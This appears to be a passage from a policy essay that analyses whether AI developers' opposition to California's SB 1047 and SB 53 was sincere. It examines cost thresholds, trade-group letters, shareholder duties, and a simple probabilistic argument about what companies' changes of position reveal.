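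Different opponents do contradict each other on this point. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) complained that SB 1047 would permanently regulate the first company to train a large model, while a competitor could train a similar one six months later and escape regulation. The final bill still had this problem, because it covered a new model only if training cost more than $100 million. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If prices fell by 30 percent in a year, the same run would cost $98 million and the rule would not apply. A law with that flaw would handicap the leading company, so it can't also be a good way to protect that company.

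The California Chamber of Commerce was inconsistent about whether the rules should cover smaller models and developers. In a 2024 alert, it said that SB 1047 could devastate start-ups, but also that the bill was too narrow because it ignored dangerous models that were cheaper to train. In 2025 it objected that SB 53 left out small developers, though covering them would have burdened the companies it had wanted to protect. A threshold based on what a model can do would solve this by covering dangerous small models and exempting harmless large ones. But the Chamber had said in a May 2024 letter that the industry was still working out how to define a highly capable model.

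### Innocent explanations

Some opposition continued because the amendments did not address its main objection. This is a good explanation for groups that wanted the law to punish misuse, and for OpenAI, which preferred federal rules. It is a weaker explanation for specific complaints that a group kept repeating after lawmakers had addressed them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047. TechNet represents many companies, so its letter is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. Anthropic wrote its own letters and reached a different conclusion, and the other members could have done the same.

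American company law gives directors wide discretion over what serves the company. It doesn't require them to lobby against safety rules, even if an executive feels bound to oppose a costly law for shareholders' sake. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so other shareholders can't easily overrule him. Lehane's 2025 letter described OpenAI as "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity", which makes it hard for OpenAI to cite a duty to shareholders. Financial pressure is still real. Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, according to Lovely, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, had said in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours".

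A company also has good reason not to accept a costly duty that its rivals don't have. This explains why it might not take precautions alone, but it is a reason to support a law that binds its competitors too. SB 1047 would have bound all the largest American developers. It would not have covered Chinese companies that don't operate in California, or later rivals whose training runs cost less than the threshold, so the concern still applies to them.

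### What the record shows about belief

Continued opposition to an amended bill is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because the amendments may not have met the objection. Suppose there is an even chance that a company's stated objection is its real one, and that once lawmakers meet it, a sincere company softens its position 80 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent of the time. If the company doesn't soften, the chance that it was sincere falls from 50 to 20 percent. But if there is only an even chance that the amendments met the objection, and neither kind of company softens when they didn't, the chance falls only to 40 percent.

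If the company softens its opposition, the chance that it was sincere rises to 80 percent in both cases. Anthropic's change of position is therefore more informative than Meta's silence. Anthropic also published a list beforehand of what would satisfy it, so outsiders could compare the list with the amended bill. The other leading developers published no comparable list.

Even a sincere objection is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. A company that sees almost no danger might support SB 53 because the bill would cost it little and supporting it looks responsible, and one that sees great danger might oppose SB 1047 because it expects the bill to fail. Expensive support is better evidence of what a company believes about the risk. Anthropic's offer to share liability for catastrophes could have cost it a great deal, while its endorsement of SB 53 mostly committed it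 to things it was already doing.

The record is a better guide to the views of Amodei and Musk than to those of Altman or Zuckerberg, because Amodei signed Anthropic's second letter himself and Musk wrote his own post. Sherman signed Meta's letter, Jason Kwon signed OpenAI's, and a state policy manager signed Anthropic's first. None of these three signatories is known for stating a probability of catastrophe.
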